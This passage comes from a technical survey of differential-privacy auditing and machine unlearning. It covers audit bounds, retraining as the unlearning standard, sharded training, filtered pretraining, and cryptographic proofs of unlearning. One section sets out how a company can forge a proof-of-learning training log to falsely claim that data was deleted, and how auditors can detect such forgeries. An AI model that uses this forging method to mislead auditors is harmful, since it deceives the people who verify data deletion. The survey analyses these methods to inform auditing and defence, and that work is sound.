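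Auditors have to estimate these rates and allow for chance. With 1,000 runs of each kind and 97.5 percent confidence bounds on TNR and FNR, the purchasing agent's 0.29 falls to about 0.12. With 100 runs of each kind, the audit can't show that ε is above zero. Large values of ε are also hard to show. Even if an attack made no mistakes in 1,000 runs of each kind, auditors using this formula could show an ε of only about 5.8, because the true error rate might be as high as 0.3 percent.

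An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm one, because a low result may mean either that the system is private or that the attack was weak. If the company had promised ε = 0.1, a lower bound of 0.12 would refute that claim.

Auditing a trained model this way would require retraining it for every coin toss. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) showed how to insert many canaries at random into a single run and guess which ones were present. This takes much less compute but gives looser bounds. More recent methods, which *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reviews, can estimate the whole trade-off between ε and δ from one run. For language models, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) plants canary texts in fine-tuning data, including pairs of rare tokens that never occur together elsewhere.

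In ordinary conditions, the lower bounds from audits are still far below the proven values. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited image classifiers trained with noise. At a proven ε of 1, every type of canary gave a lower bound close to zero. At a proven ε of 10, two versions of the paper's own canaries gave average lower bounds of 0.72 and 0.98. The true values may be lower than the proven ones, but such results can't show how much lower.

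Some published audits also overstate the lower bound on ε. An auditor must set a threshold for how confident a guess has to be to count, and several auditors chose the one that gave the highest ε on the same scores they were analysing. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) recalculated their results. For one audit that had seemed nearly exact, the best valid lower bound was 74 percent smaller than the reported one at a theoretical ε of 1, and 12 percent smaller at 10.

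*Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) explains that the definition covers all pairs of inputs that differ in one unit, while auditors who see only outputs usually test one chosen pair. This gap is the main obstacle, and better attacks would not remove it. For example, the purchasing agent might pass the test with a thousand emails and fail with the next one.

Gilbert and McMillan proved that checking even a single pair of inputs can be infeasible. They first showed that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a tester can reliably reject a faulty system after r runs on each of two inputs, D and D′. An attacker who has r outputs from an unknown one of these inputs can generate r more from D and give both samples to the tester. If the unknown input is D, both samples come from the same distribution and the tester accepts them. If it is D′, the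 tester rejects them, so the attacker learns which input was used. If a small r is enough for the test, then the guarantee being tested can't have been strong.

They also proved that no finite number of runs can verify a guarantee with δ = 0. An agent might make a forbidden payment once in a trillion runs without the email and once in a billion with it. This thousandfold rise requires an ε of at least 6.9, but a tester would need about a billion runs with the email to expect to see one payment, and the probabilities could always be smaller. When δ is above zero, testing is possible, but detecting errors about as small as δ takes on the order of 1/δ² runs for each input. For VaultGemma's δ, that would be more than 10¹⁹ training runs.

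A description of the system's output probabilities makes testing easier, even if the tester doesn't trust the description. A guarantee with δ = 0 then becomes testable, provided that no output is too rare. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either outsiders must settle for a weak guarantee or the owner must give them more information or access.

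## Retraining without the data as the standard for unlearning

A company has to choose private training before it trains the model, and the limit on influence then applies equally to every example. Deletion requests come later and concern particular data. Suppose the purchasing agent's model learned to favour supplier B partly from an article in its training set, and the article's author now wants it removed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that a limit on the article's influence won't satisfy an author who wants it to have none.

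The direct remedy is to discard the model and train a new one without the article. Research on machine unlearning takes the result as its standard and looks for cheaper ways to reach it. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data and S the forget set, meaning the examples to remove. An unlearning procedure U, which starts from the trained model, is exact if

U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution as A(D without S).

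The comparison has to be between distributions of models because training is random. The starting weights, the order of the batches and the timing of parallel processors all vary, so two retrainings on identical data give different models. Suppose five retrainings without the article produce models that pick B with probability 0.52, 0.57, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.68. A model that picks B with probability 0.66 after unlearning could easily have come from a sixth retraining. A procedure that always returned a model with a probability of exactly 0.60 would fail, because its results would not vary as those of real retrainings do.

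Exactness is therefore a property of the procedure, not of any single model. Bourtoule and colleagues note that training on the same data can produce different weights, and that different datasets can produce the same weights. So an outsider can't confirm from the weights alone that the company retrained.

### Approximate unlearning and differential privacy

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, relaxed the standard by borrowing ε and δ from differential privacy. For every set R of possible models, their definition requires

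P(U(A(D), S, D) in R) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without S) in R) + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning.

The formula looks like differential privacy, but differential privacy compares one training procedure on two sets of data, whereas the unlearning definition compares two procedures, unlearning and retraining, after a particular request. The unlearning procedure may also read the forget set to remove it.

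A procedure can therefore meet the unlearning definition without being private. Suppose the agent's model is a count of the reviews that recommend B, and the agent orders from B if the count is above 500. The count is 501 when one of those reviewers asks for deletion, so the company subtracts one. A fresh count would also give 500, so the unlearning is exact. But the original count was not private, because removing one of those reviews would certainly change whether the agent orders from B.

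Now suppose the company adds Laplace noise with scale 10 to the count, which makes it differentially private with ε = 0.1 for each review. A customer asks it to delete 20 reviews, all recommending B, and the company keeps the old noisy count. Some results are e², or about 7.4, times as likely under the old count as under a fresh noisy count of the remaining reviews. The old count is still differentially private with ε = 0.1 for each review, but keeping it does not unlearn the 20 reviews together at ε = 0.1. Keeping it would have been enough to unlearn a single review at that level, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) observe about private training in general in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, but it would still have failed the exact standard.

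Neither version of the unlearning definition protects against someone who compares the old model with the new one. Anyone who saw the count fall from 501 to 500 knows what the deleted review recommended. The attack in *TRACE* (2026), which had access to both the old and new language models, recovered 5 percent of the deleted samples word for word even after full retraining.

The standard also rules out some procedures that completely remove the influence of deleted data. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a procedure that answers every deletion request by returning the same untrained model. No deleted data can influence that model, but it is very different from a retrained one.

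### How much an example contributed

Vitaly Feldman's memorization score measures what a training example contributed to the model's handling of that same example. For an example with input x and label y, the score is

P(model gives y for x, if trained with the example) − P(model gives y for x, if trained without it).

Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a photograph of a cat that someone has labelled "chair". If 95 percent of models trained with the photograph call it a chair, and 1 percent of models trained without it do, the score is the difference, 0.94. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the figures might be 97 and 95 percent, giving a score of 0.02, because the model learns nearly as much from the other cat photographs.

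Cross-influence applies the same subtraction to a different example. If models trained with the article about B pick B for a certain order 70 percent of the time, and models trained without it do so 60 percent of the time, the article's cross-influence on that choice is 0.10. An article could have a high memorization score and no cross-influence on orders if the model can recite it but chooses suppliers as it would have without it.

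Measuring these scores directly for a data set of 50,000 examples, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 percent of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each photograph was in about 1,400 of the training sets and missing from about 600, so they could use the same 2,000 models to score every photograph.

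About 32 percent of the photographs scored at least 0.3. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training photograph raised accuracy on a test photograph by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. Most of the test photographs in these pairs depended this strongly on only one training photograph, so deleting a single example can noticeably change a model's answer about another.

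Random subsets also partly reveal the influence of duplicates. Suppose the data contains two copies of an article, and either is enough to teach a model a fact. Removing one copy from the full data changes nothing, so the ordinary score is 0. In the random subsets, the other copy is missing about 30 percent of the time, so each copy scores about 0.3.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extends the score to text. According to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), the extended score replaces the probability of the right label with any measure of the model's accuracy on the example. The 2021 paper found memorization in all three text collections it examined, but its models were orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3.

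### What a retrained model may still know

Retraining removes only what the forget set added. If 50 websites reprinted the article about B and the forget set contains one copy, the retrained model still learns from the other 49. It may also learn the same facts from independent reports, or infer them. An unlearned model that still favours B could therefore meet the standard.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, accept this consequence. They argue that a correctly unlearned model should be able to use any information that the remaining data contains. They also accept that a retrained model may give a false answer to a question the original model answered correctly. A company that wants the model never to discuss B, wherever the model learned about it, is setting a policy about outputs, and retraining without the article won't enforce that policy.

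In another respect, the standard is stricter than people may expect. Suppose a company trained its model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and must now make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse every problem in that data set and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on them. Yoon and colleagues call this effect a derived capability. If a model retrained without the data would lack the skill, the unlearned model must lose it too, however useful it is.

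### Removing examples or removing a concept

People who ask for unlearning often want to remove more than the examples they can list. Suppose the company finds three articles that make false claims about B and suspects that the training data contains many more. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- Untraining aims for a model that matches one retrained without the three articles.
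- Unlearning, in their sense, aims for a model that matches one retrained without any text that makes such claims. The three articles only illustrate what to remove.

If the model would have picked up the claims without the three articles, correct untraining leaves it almost unchanged, while unlearning may have to change it a lot. A method that works for one goal can therefore fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which untraining methods failed badly when the forget set held only part of the corrupted data. Tests also need to match the goal, because an auditor may find no sign that the three articles were in the training data even though the model still repeats the claims.

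The broader goal is harder to define. Three articles could be examples of false claims about B, praise for B or trade journalism in general, and retraining without each category would give a different model. Triantafillou and colleagues also exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because many kinds of training data contribute to them and there may be no natural set to remove.

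Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction but use the word "unlearning" the opposite way. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing specified examples, and call the other goals suppression, editing or refusal. The name matters little, but their complaint about benchmarks is serious. RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world knowledge, uses no retrained model for comparison. WMDP counts lower accuracy on hazardous topics as success. TOFU includes a retrained model for comparison, but several later papers used the benchmark without it. On a test that only checks for wrong or missing answers, a model that refuses to answer can score higher than one retrained without the data.

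### Whether the retrained model is out of reach

Critics reply that nobody can retrain the largest models for each request. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) treats retraining as computationally intractable for language models, and adds that real deployments lack full access to the original data and to a retrained model. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Lizzo and Heck consider even partial retraining too expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters.

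Yoon and colleagues answer that a standard's meaning doesn't depend on how expensive it is to meet. They ask researchers who cannot retrain to name the best available substitute and say what it fails to capture. The substitute might be a smaller model, a rerun of only the stage that used the data, or a checkpoint from before the data was used.

This is a good answer about terminology, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. An earlier checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned afterwards from legitimate data, and a small model may memorize different things from a large one. Two papers work around this problem. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) plants invented facts in a controlled setting where retraining is practical, which provides a true reference, though not for a deployed model. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) trains two small assistant models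 to estimate how a retrained model's predictions would differ. This method can adjust a larger model, but only towards that estimate.

### Keeping everything else the same

Bourtoule and colleagues specify that retraining should keep all other settings the same, but the forget set may have helped determine those settings. Suppose the company tried ten learning rates on the full data and kept the best. Retraining with that learning rate preserves at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about the deleted data. A strict counterfactual holds fixed only what the forget set did not cause, so the company would have to repeat the search without the forget set. Whether the retraining standard requires this depends on whether A includes the search or only the final run.

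Later training stages can preserve much more. Companies often fine-tune a model on text that an earlier version wrote. If the article about B shaped that text, retraining the first stage without the article but reusing the old fine-tuning data brings the article's influence back. Subliminal learning shows that the texts can carry this influence without mentioning B.

A deletion request can itself depend on other people's data. Cianfarani and Cohen's *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls requests adaptive if they respond to earlier changes in the model. In the paper's example, Alice first decides against deletion. Weeks later, the model has started to repeat her personal information after other people's deletions, so she asks for her data to be deleted. Her request depends on the model, and through it on everyone else's data.

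Chourasia and Shah show with four numbers how this can defeat even perfect retraining. The training data is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}, and the model is the sum:

1. With −1 in the data, the sum is −1. With 1 in the data, it is 1.
2. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise everyone with a positive number does.
3. In the first case only 2 remains, and in the second only −2.
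4. The company retrains perfectly and publishes 2 or −2.

The company has deleted the number, whether it was −1 or 1, but anyone who knows how people react can tell from the new model which it was, because the number determined who else left. Similarly, an email's content can determine whether an agent deletes the email.

Chourasia and Shah therefore compare the new model with the output of some process that never saw the deleted record or any request it influenced. They prove that differential privacy for the remaining records helps meet this standard. Suppose a procedure stays within a limit ε₁ when people fix their requests in advance, and its models are differentially private with parameter ε₂. If people see p published models before making their requests, the limit becomes ε₁ + pε₂, with all three figures measured in Rényi divergence. So protecting deleted data requires some privacy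 when requests depend on the model, although the exact standard requires none when they don't.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a form of training, called SISA, that makes exact retraining cheaper:

1. Split the data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data in slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
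3. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for deletion, find the shard and slice that contain the example. Restore the copy saved before that slice, and retrain that one model from there without the example.

No other model was trained on the example, so this applies the checkpoint method for agents to the training of one shard's model. But the reference for comparison is a sharded system retrained from scratch, so the company has to adopt the sharded design from the start.

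With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed eight deletions from a data set of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number images 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, SISA processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model substantially reduced this loss.

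The savings shrink as more requests affect more shards. If a company handles its requests together and they fall randomly across 20 shards, eight requests affect about 34 percent of the shards on average, and 39 affect about 86 percent. Accuracy also suffers because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Lizzo and Heck also cite the special training process and extra storage as drawbacks, and conclude that such designs are rarely practical for modern language models.

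*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta et al., 2021) showed that adaptive requests can also break SISA's guarantee. Suppose people can see which examples one of the 20 models has memorized, and they ask the company to delete only those until that model's shard is empty. Full retraining would spread the remaining data over all 20 shards and almost never leave one empty.

Chourasia and Shah prove that a procedure can meet the approximate definition of unlearning at every release and still reveal a deleted record over many releases, if it keeps hidden state that the record influenced. Saved copies of the model can be such state, so a company that uses SISA has to delete every copy saved after the record entered training.

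### Models trained on filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats, to see whether removing that text would keep a model ignorant of the subject. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage.

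The terms also occur in harmless biology, and O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so the experiment is closer to removing a concept than to removing listed examples. They chose to hold the amount of training constant at 550 billion tokens per model, which meant that the filtered models saw some of the remaining text more than once. Training those models on fewer tokens would have avoided the repetition, but the models would then have differed in how much training they received.

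The filtered models scored at chance when judging possible answers about the filtered subject one at a time, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models given safeguards only after training could resist.

A filter can remove only what it detects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling at scale as the critical difficulty. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes output information that seemed to be absent from their training data, and that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. It therefore filters single tokens instead of whole documents.

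The filtered models could still use the information when it was in their context. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, a model saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version even though they didn't already know the facts.

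Some safeguards prevent this too, but they move the model away from the retraining standard. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the filtered models worse at the open-book questions. *DETER* (2026) reports that, in models with up to a billion parameters, actively suppressing medical knowledge during training made it substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did. A model that can't use a text it is given, or that learns a subject more slowly than a model never trained on it, behaves differently from a model retrained without the data. That difference may be an advantage for safety, but it means the model doesn't meet the standard for non-influence.

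The open-book result also applies to the purchasing agent. Even if the company retrained the model from scratch with every copy of the article about B removed from the training data, the agent could still find the article through a web search and order from B because of it.

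## Why approximate unlearning does not inherit the guarantee

Suppose the purchasing agent's model picks supplier B for a certain order with probability 0.70, partly because of an article in its training data. Models retrained without the article pick B with probability 0.60 on average. Instead of retraining, the company adjusts the weights, which takes less computation, and the model then picks B with probability 0.61. This shows a close match on only one order. The model may still pick B more often than the retrained models do on other orders, and a little further training may bring the probability on this order back to 0.70.

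Some low-compute adjustments miss part of the influence by design. In amnesiac unlearning, the company records how far each batch containing the article moved the weights, and later subtracts those moves. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the article also affected later moves. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. The article raises it by 0.4, and the next example moves it halfway from there to 1, which gives 0.7. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.3, but training without the article would have given 0.5.

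### Forging a training log

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that comparing weights can never establish that a model has unlearned something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each training step moves the weights by the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Different batches can have almost the same average, so different data sets can lead to the same weights.
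2. If some data set without the article could have produced the company's current weights, then those weights already pass any test that looks only at weights. The company can change nothing and claim to have unlearned the article.
3. A log of the whole training run seems to solve this. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the log contains the saved weights after each step, the batch for that step and the training settings. An auditor repeats each step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the next saved weights. The auditor has to allow a small error because computers round numbers differently.
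4. The company can exploit this allowance. It replaces every batch that contains the article with another batch that has nearly the same average gradient, and leaves the saved weights as they are. The forged log passes, and the article appears nowhere in it.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of an algorithm, and that a company has to give auditors evidence that it ran the algorithm. Proof-of-learning was meant to expose thieves, who have only the final model and would have to invent a whole log. But a model's owner already has a genuine log and needs to fake only a few steps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) add in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* that the scheme gave up rigorous security guarantees to work for large networks.

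Large batches make forging easier. If the updates from single examples have total variance σ², the average over b random examples lies at least r away from the overall mean with probability at most σ²/(br²). With σ² = 1, r = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this bound is 1 percent. Any two batches whose average updates are within r of the mean have averages within 2r of each other, so with large enough batches almost any batch can replace any other.

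To forge one step, Thudi and colleagues draw a pool of examples that excludes the article, form M random batches from it, compute the update from each, and keep the batch whose update is closest to the recorded one. A run of ten passes through the data uses the article ten times, so forging the log with M = 400 takes 4,000 gradient computations. On LeNet5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the forged steps were within 10⁻⁴ of the saved weights, and within about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when all the replacements came from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data, so a company could use such a log to claim that it had forgotten nearly all of its training data.

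A forged log shows that training without the article could have produced these weights, but not that it was at all likely to. The forger also chooses the replacement batches to match updates that the article helped produce, so the article still determines the weights through that choice. Thudi and colleagues extend their argument to distributions of models by letting the company choose its batches with suitable probabilities, but those probabilities would depend on the article too. Forging therefore refutes the idea that an auditor can check the retraining standard from the weights or from a log that the company wrote, but it doesn't refute the standard itself, which compares procedures.

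### When an auditor can detect a forgery

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) asked whether the errors in forged steps could pass for rounding errors. They trained four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, recomputed the steps from the honest logs ten times, and recorded the largest errors. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, no error was much larger than 10⁻⁶. Errors for LeNet5 were around 10⁻⁸, a hundred times smaller than those in the best forgeries by Thudi and colleagues. They then ran the published forging attacks on the same logs.

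| What the forger replaces | Forging error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|
| The whole batch, in 32-bit or float16 arithmetic | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch, in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format | About 100 times as large |
| One example in the batch, in 32-bit or float16 arithmetic | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in a batch of 100, in bfloat16 | From about the same size to 10 times as large |

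Forging a single example works best when the model already predicts it well, because its gradient is then small and replacing it barely changes the update. But the forger has to replace every appearance of the example, including those early in training, when its gradient is usually large.

An auditor who knows how large the errors in honest logs are can therefore catch the existing attacks, but choosing the threshold is difficult. An auditor whose own graphics card gives errors of 10⁻⁸ might set the threshold there and then reject an honest company whose log came from a different card, because such a log can contain errors of up to 10⁻⁶.

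Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, considers an auditor who accepts no error at all, which is feasible if the auditor has the original hardware, software and random seeds. All 55 saved states tested, from three small image networks, were provably impossible to forge at the training step tested. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) attributes the conflict with earlier findings to the definition of forgeability, because the same states count as forgeable if a small error is acceptable. But Baluta found that even differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by adding numbers in a different order, grew over five passes through the data until the models diverged.

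Baluta's proof covers batches built from existing training examples, but a forger could also invent examples. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues write exact forgery as a system of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. Most are invalid because pixel values fall outside the range 0 to 255 or the labels make no sense. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

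Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacements are. If the replacement's gradient must match the original's within a tolerance e, the volume of qualifying data points shrinks at least as fast as e^((d−r)/2). Here d is the number of values in a data point, and r counts the directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times as strict makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. Dixit and colleagues infer that forged data would look unusual and that statistical tests could expose it. This seems right for invented data and strict tolerances, but is less convincing for the attack of Thudi and colleagues, which uses only real training examples and a looser tolerance.

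All of these replies assume that the auditor has a complete log. Saving the weights of a language model after each of 100,000 training steps would take about 200 terabytes if the model had a billion weights at two bytes each. Without a log, the auditor has to go back to inspecting weights.

### Two training histories and one unlearning rule

Many unlearning methods that need little compute use only the forget set. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of the training updates so that the model predicts the forget set less well. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods local and asks whether they can reproduce a retrained model's predictions. Companies train models in stages, and two models can see the same data in different orders. A local method doesn't take that order into account.

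Yu and colleagues prove their main theorem for linear regression with more weights than data. One model trains on data set A and then B, and the other on B and then A. Each stage keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then apply gradient ascent with step size η to the same k forget examples, which have inputs X and labels y:

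θ → θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y).

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the labels. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

M is positive in the directions of weight space that affect predictions on the forget examples, so every step widens the gap in those directions by at least a constant factor. If that factor is 1.1, a gap of 0.01 grows to at least 1.17 after 50 steps. M is zero in all other directions, and the gap there does not change.

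The theorem turns this into a statement about predictions. For a random test set of m inputs, with m at least k, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions eventually satisfies

difference ≥ (s² ‖PΔ₀‖² / 4m) × (1 + ρ)²ᵗ.

PΔ₀ is the part of the initial gap that lies in the directions of the forget examples, s measures how strongly the test inputs respond to those directions, and ρ is a positive growth rate that depends on M and PΔ₀. If both models were within 0.01 of the same retrained model, measured this way, they would be within 0.04 of each other. Once the gap between them exceeds 0.04, at least one of them is not within 0.01 of the retrained model.

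Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, and in this setting it can push even a single model's predictions off without limit. Some of the exponential growth in the gap between the unlearned models therefore comes from the method's instability, and a sensible company would stop after a few steps. The theorem also compares both models with one target, although retraining in two orders could give two targets. The distance between those targets would stay fixed while the gap between the unlearned models grew, so the conclusion still holds for long runs. Short runs have to be tested by experiment.

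Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. The training had four stages: instruction following, facts about invented authors, grade-school mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or fourth and kept the other three in the same order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals. Removing that stage leaves the same three stages in the same order, so here all four versions of a model share one retraining target.

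The table shows how far one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal, counting 20 paraphrases as well.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.48 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 0.33 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 0.62 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 2.9 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

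Models were slowest to forget what they had learned last. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely. Yu and colleagues used a smaller step size for the two largest models, so those scores are not comparable with the others. They also tried two other local methods, NPO and SimNPO. The pattern held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The paper reports one exception, but its scores show two. In the two largest models, the change in mathematics accuracy after unlearning also differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

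Models that start from different probabilities need different drops to reach the same target, so different drops alone don't prove failure. But in the two smaller Llama models, versions that began unlearning with almost identical predictions diverged within a few steps, so they couldn't all be approaching the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues did not train that model, so the experiment doesn't show which version came closest to it.

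The training order also affected whether a model that unlearned one phrasing of an answer forgot the other. In a separate test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned two phrasings of each unsafe answer and then unlearned one of them. The other phrasing also became unlikely for two of the six training orders, but remained for the other four. If a company used unlearning to remove one article praising B, its model could similarly retain a paraphrase, depending on what the model learned before and after the article.

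The result doesn't apply to methods that also use the retained data, to methods that prepare for deletion during training (such as sharded training), or to certified methods with stronger assumptions. Yu and colleagues doubt that using retained data scales well, because the amount a method needs tends to grow with the variety of the data.

### Matching outputs and different representations

A model whose outputs look right may still differ internally from a retrained one. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made image classifiers forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and compared them with ten classifiers retrained without that class. They measured internal similarity with centered kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same images in their second-to-last layer and gives 1 for a perfect match.

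| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes | Membership test score | Similarity to retrained models on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 81.1% | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.74% | 26.3% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 40.2% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.87% | 4.2% | 0.087 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.39% | 4.9% | 0.603 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.36% | 10.8% | 0.627 |

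The four unlearning methods in the table match retraining almost exactly in accuracy. Similarities between pairs of retrained models ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. All seven methods that Yong and colleagues tested produced models whose similarity to the retrained ones fell below that range, while another retrained model, held out as a check, fell inside it. SCRUB and amnesiac unlearning each left the classifier less similar to the retrained models than it had been before unlearning.

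The outputs match less closely than the accuracies suggest. Researchers usually count a low membership score as good, but the retrained model scores 26.3 percent, so a model that scores 4 or 5 percent also differs from the retrained model. An internal difference doesn't show that the forgotten images still have an influence. An unlearning method can damage a network in ways unrelated to those images, which may explain the very low similarity after amnesiac unlearning. Two networks can also give identical outputs from different internal values if the last layer compensates for the difference.

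The same pattern appeared with harder image datasets, a larger network and a vision transformer, but each of those comparisons used only one retrained model. Yong and colleagues did not test language models.

### How quickly forgotten knowledge returns

Further training gives more direct evidence of leftover influence. If a model relearns the forget set faster than a retrained model learns it, the unlearning probably did not remove all of the set's influence. Yong and colleagues trained their classifiers on five images from the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on new images of that class.

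| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | | |

SSD and POUR-D recovered the forgotten class sooner than any retrained model and lost less of their other abilities while doing so. SCRUB appeared to recover it fastest, but its classifier had no accuracy on the other classes, so it may have been assigning the forgotten label to almost everything. The amnesiac classifier never recovered the class, which is consistent with the method having damaged it. These figures show that leftover influence can exist, but three runs per method give only a rough estimate of its size.

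The test needs the retrained models for comparison because they can also learn the class from five images. Without that comparison, a report that an unlearned model "relearned" something after brief training shows little. The language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data gave a similar result, resisting relearning far longer than models given safeguards only after training.

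### What a membership test can show

A membership test tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Researchers often run this test after unlearning and treat failure to detect the example as evidence of success. But a model unlearned with SSD scored far below the retrained model on the test and still relearned the forgotten class faster than the retrained model did, which suggests that it had kept some information about the class.

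A test can also fail to detect an example for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Some examples are undetectable even in a model that trained on them, because the model learned the same thing from similar examples. Baluta found that the success of several membership tests depends on the model's size and on how much its predictions vary between training runs. Which factors matter most also depends on the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. A failed test may therefore be better evidence about the model or the test than about the article, just as a weak attack in an audit of differential privacy is poor evidence about the true ε.

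A positive result is not conclusive either, because the retained data may include a reprint of the article. An example that is hard to detect can still affect other behaviour, and that effect is what matters for the agent's orders.

### Proving that the company ran the algorithm

If weights, outputs and logs can't settle the matter, the company can instead prove that it carried out an agreed procedure. Eisenhofer and colleagues give the first cryptographic definition of such a proof. They use a SNARK, a short proof that a computation was carried out correctly, which anyone can check faster than they could repeat the computation. For the article about B, the protocol would work like this:

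1. The company commits to its training data and proves that an agreed training algorithm produced the model from that data.
2. The author asks for the article's deletion.
3. The company runs an agreed unlearning algorithm and proves that this produced the new model and the new data set.
4. It gives the author a proof that the article's record is not in the new data set.
5. After every later update, it proves that it has not put the record back.

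Step 1 prevents the company from starting with a model that never had anything to do with the article. Step 5 is there because the company could otherwise give a proof about one moment and restore the article the next day.

The proof covers a record, which is a piece of data with an identification number. If the company invents a user who submits the same article, the copy gets a new number and the proof remains valid. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, because an honest user might also submit the same text. They also assume that the company can verify who is asking for deletion and that the cryptography is secure.

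The proof also doesn't show how well the unlearning algorithm works. The framework allows amnesiac unlearning and gradient ascent as well as retraining, so a company could prove that it ran a method that leaves most of the influence in place. A proof of execution gives the retraining guarantee only if the procedure was retraining or something provably equivalent.

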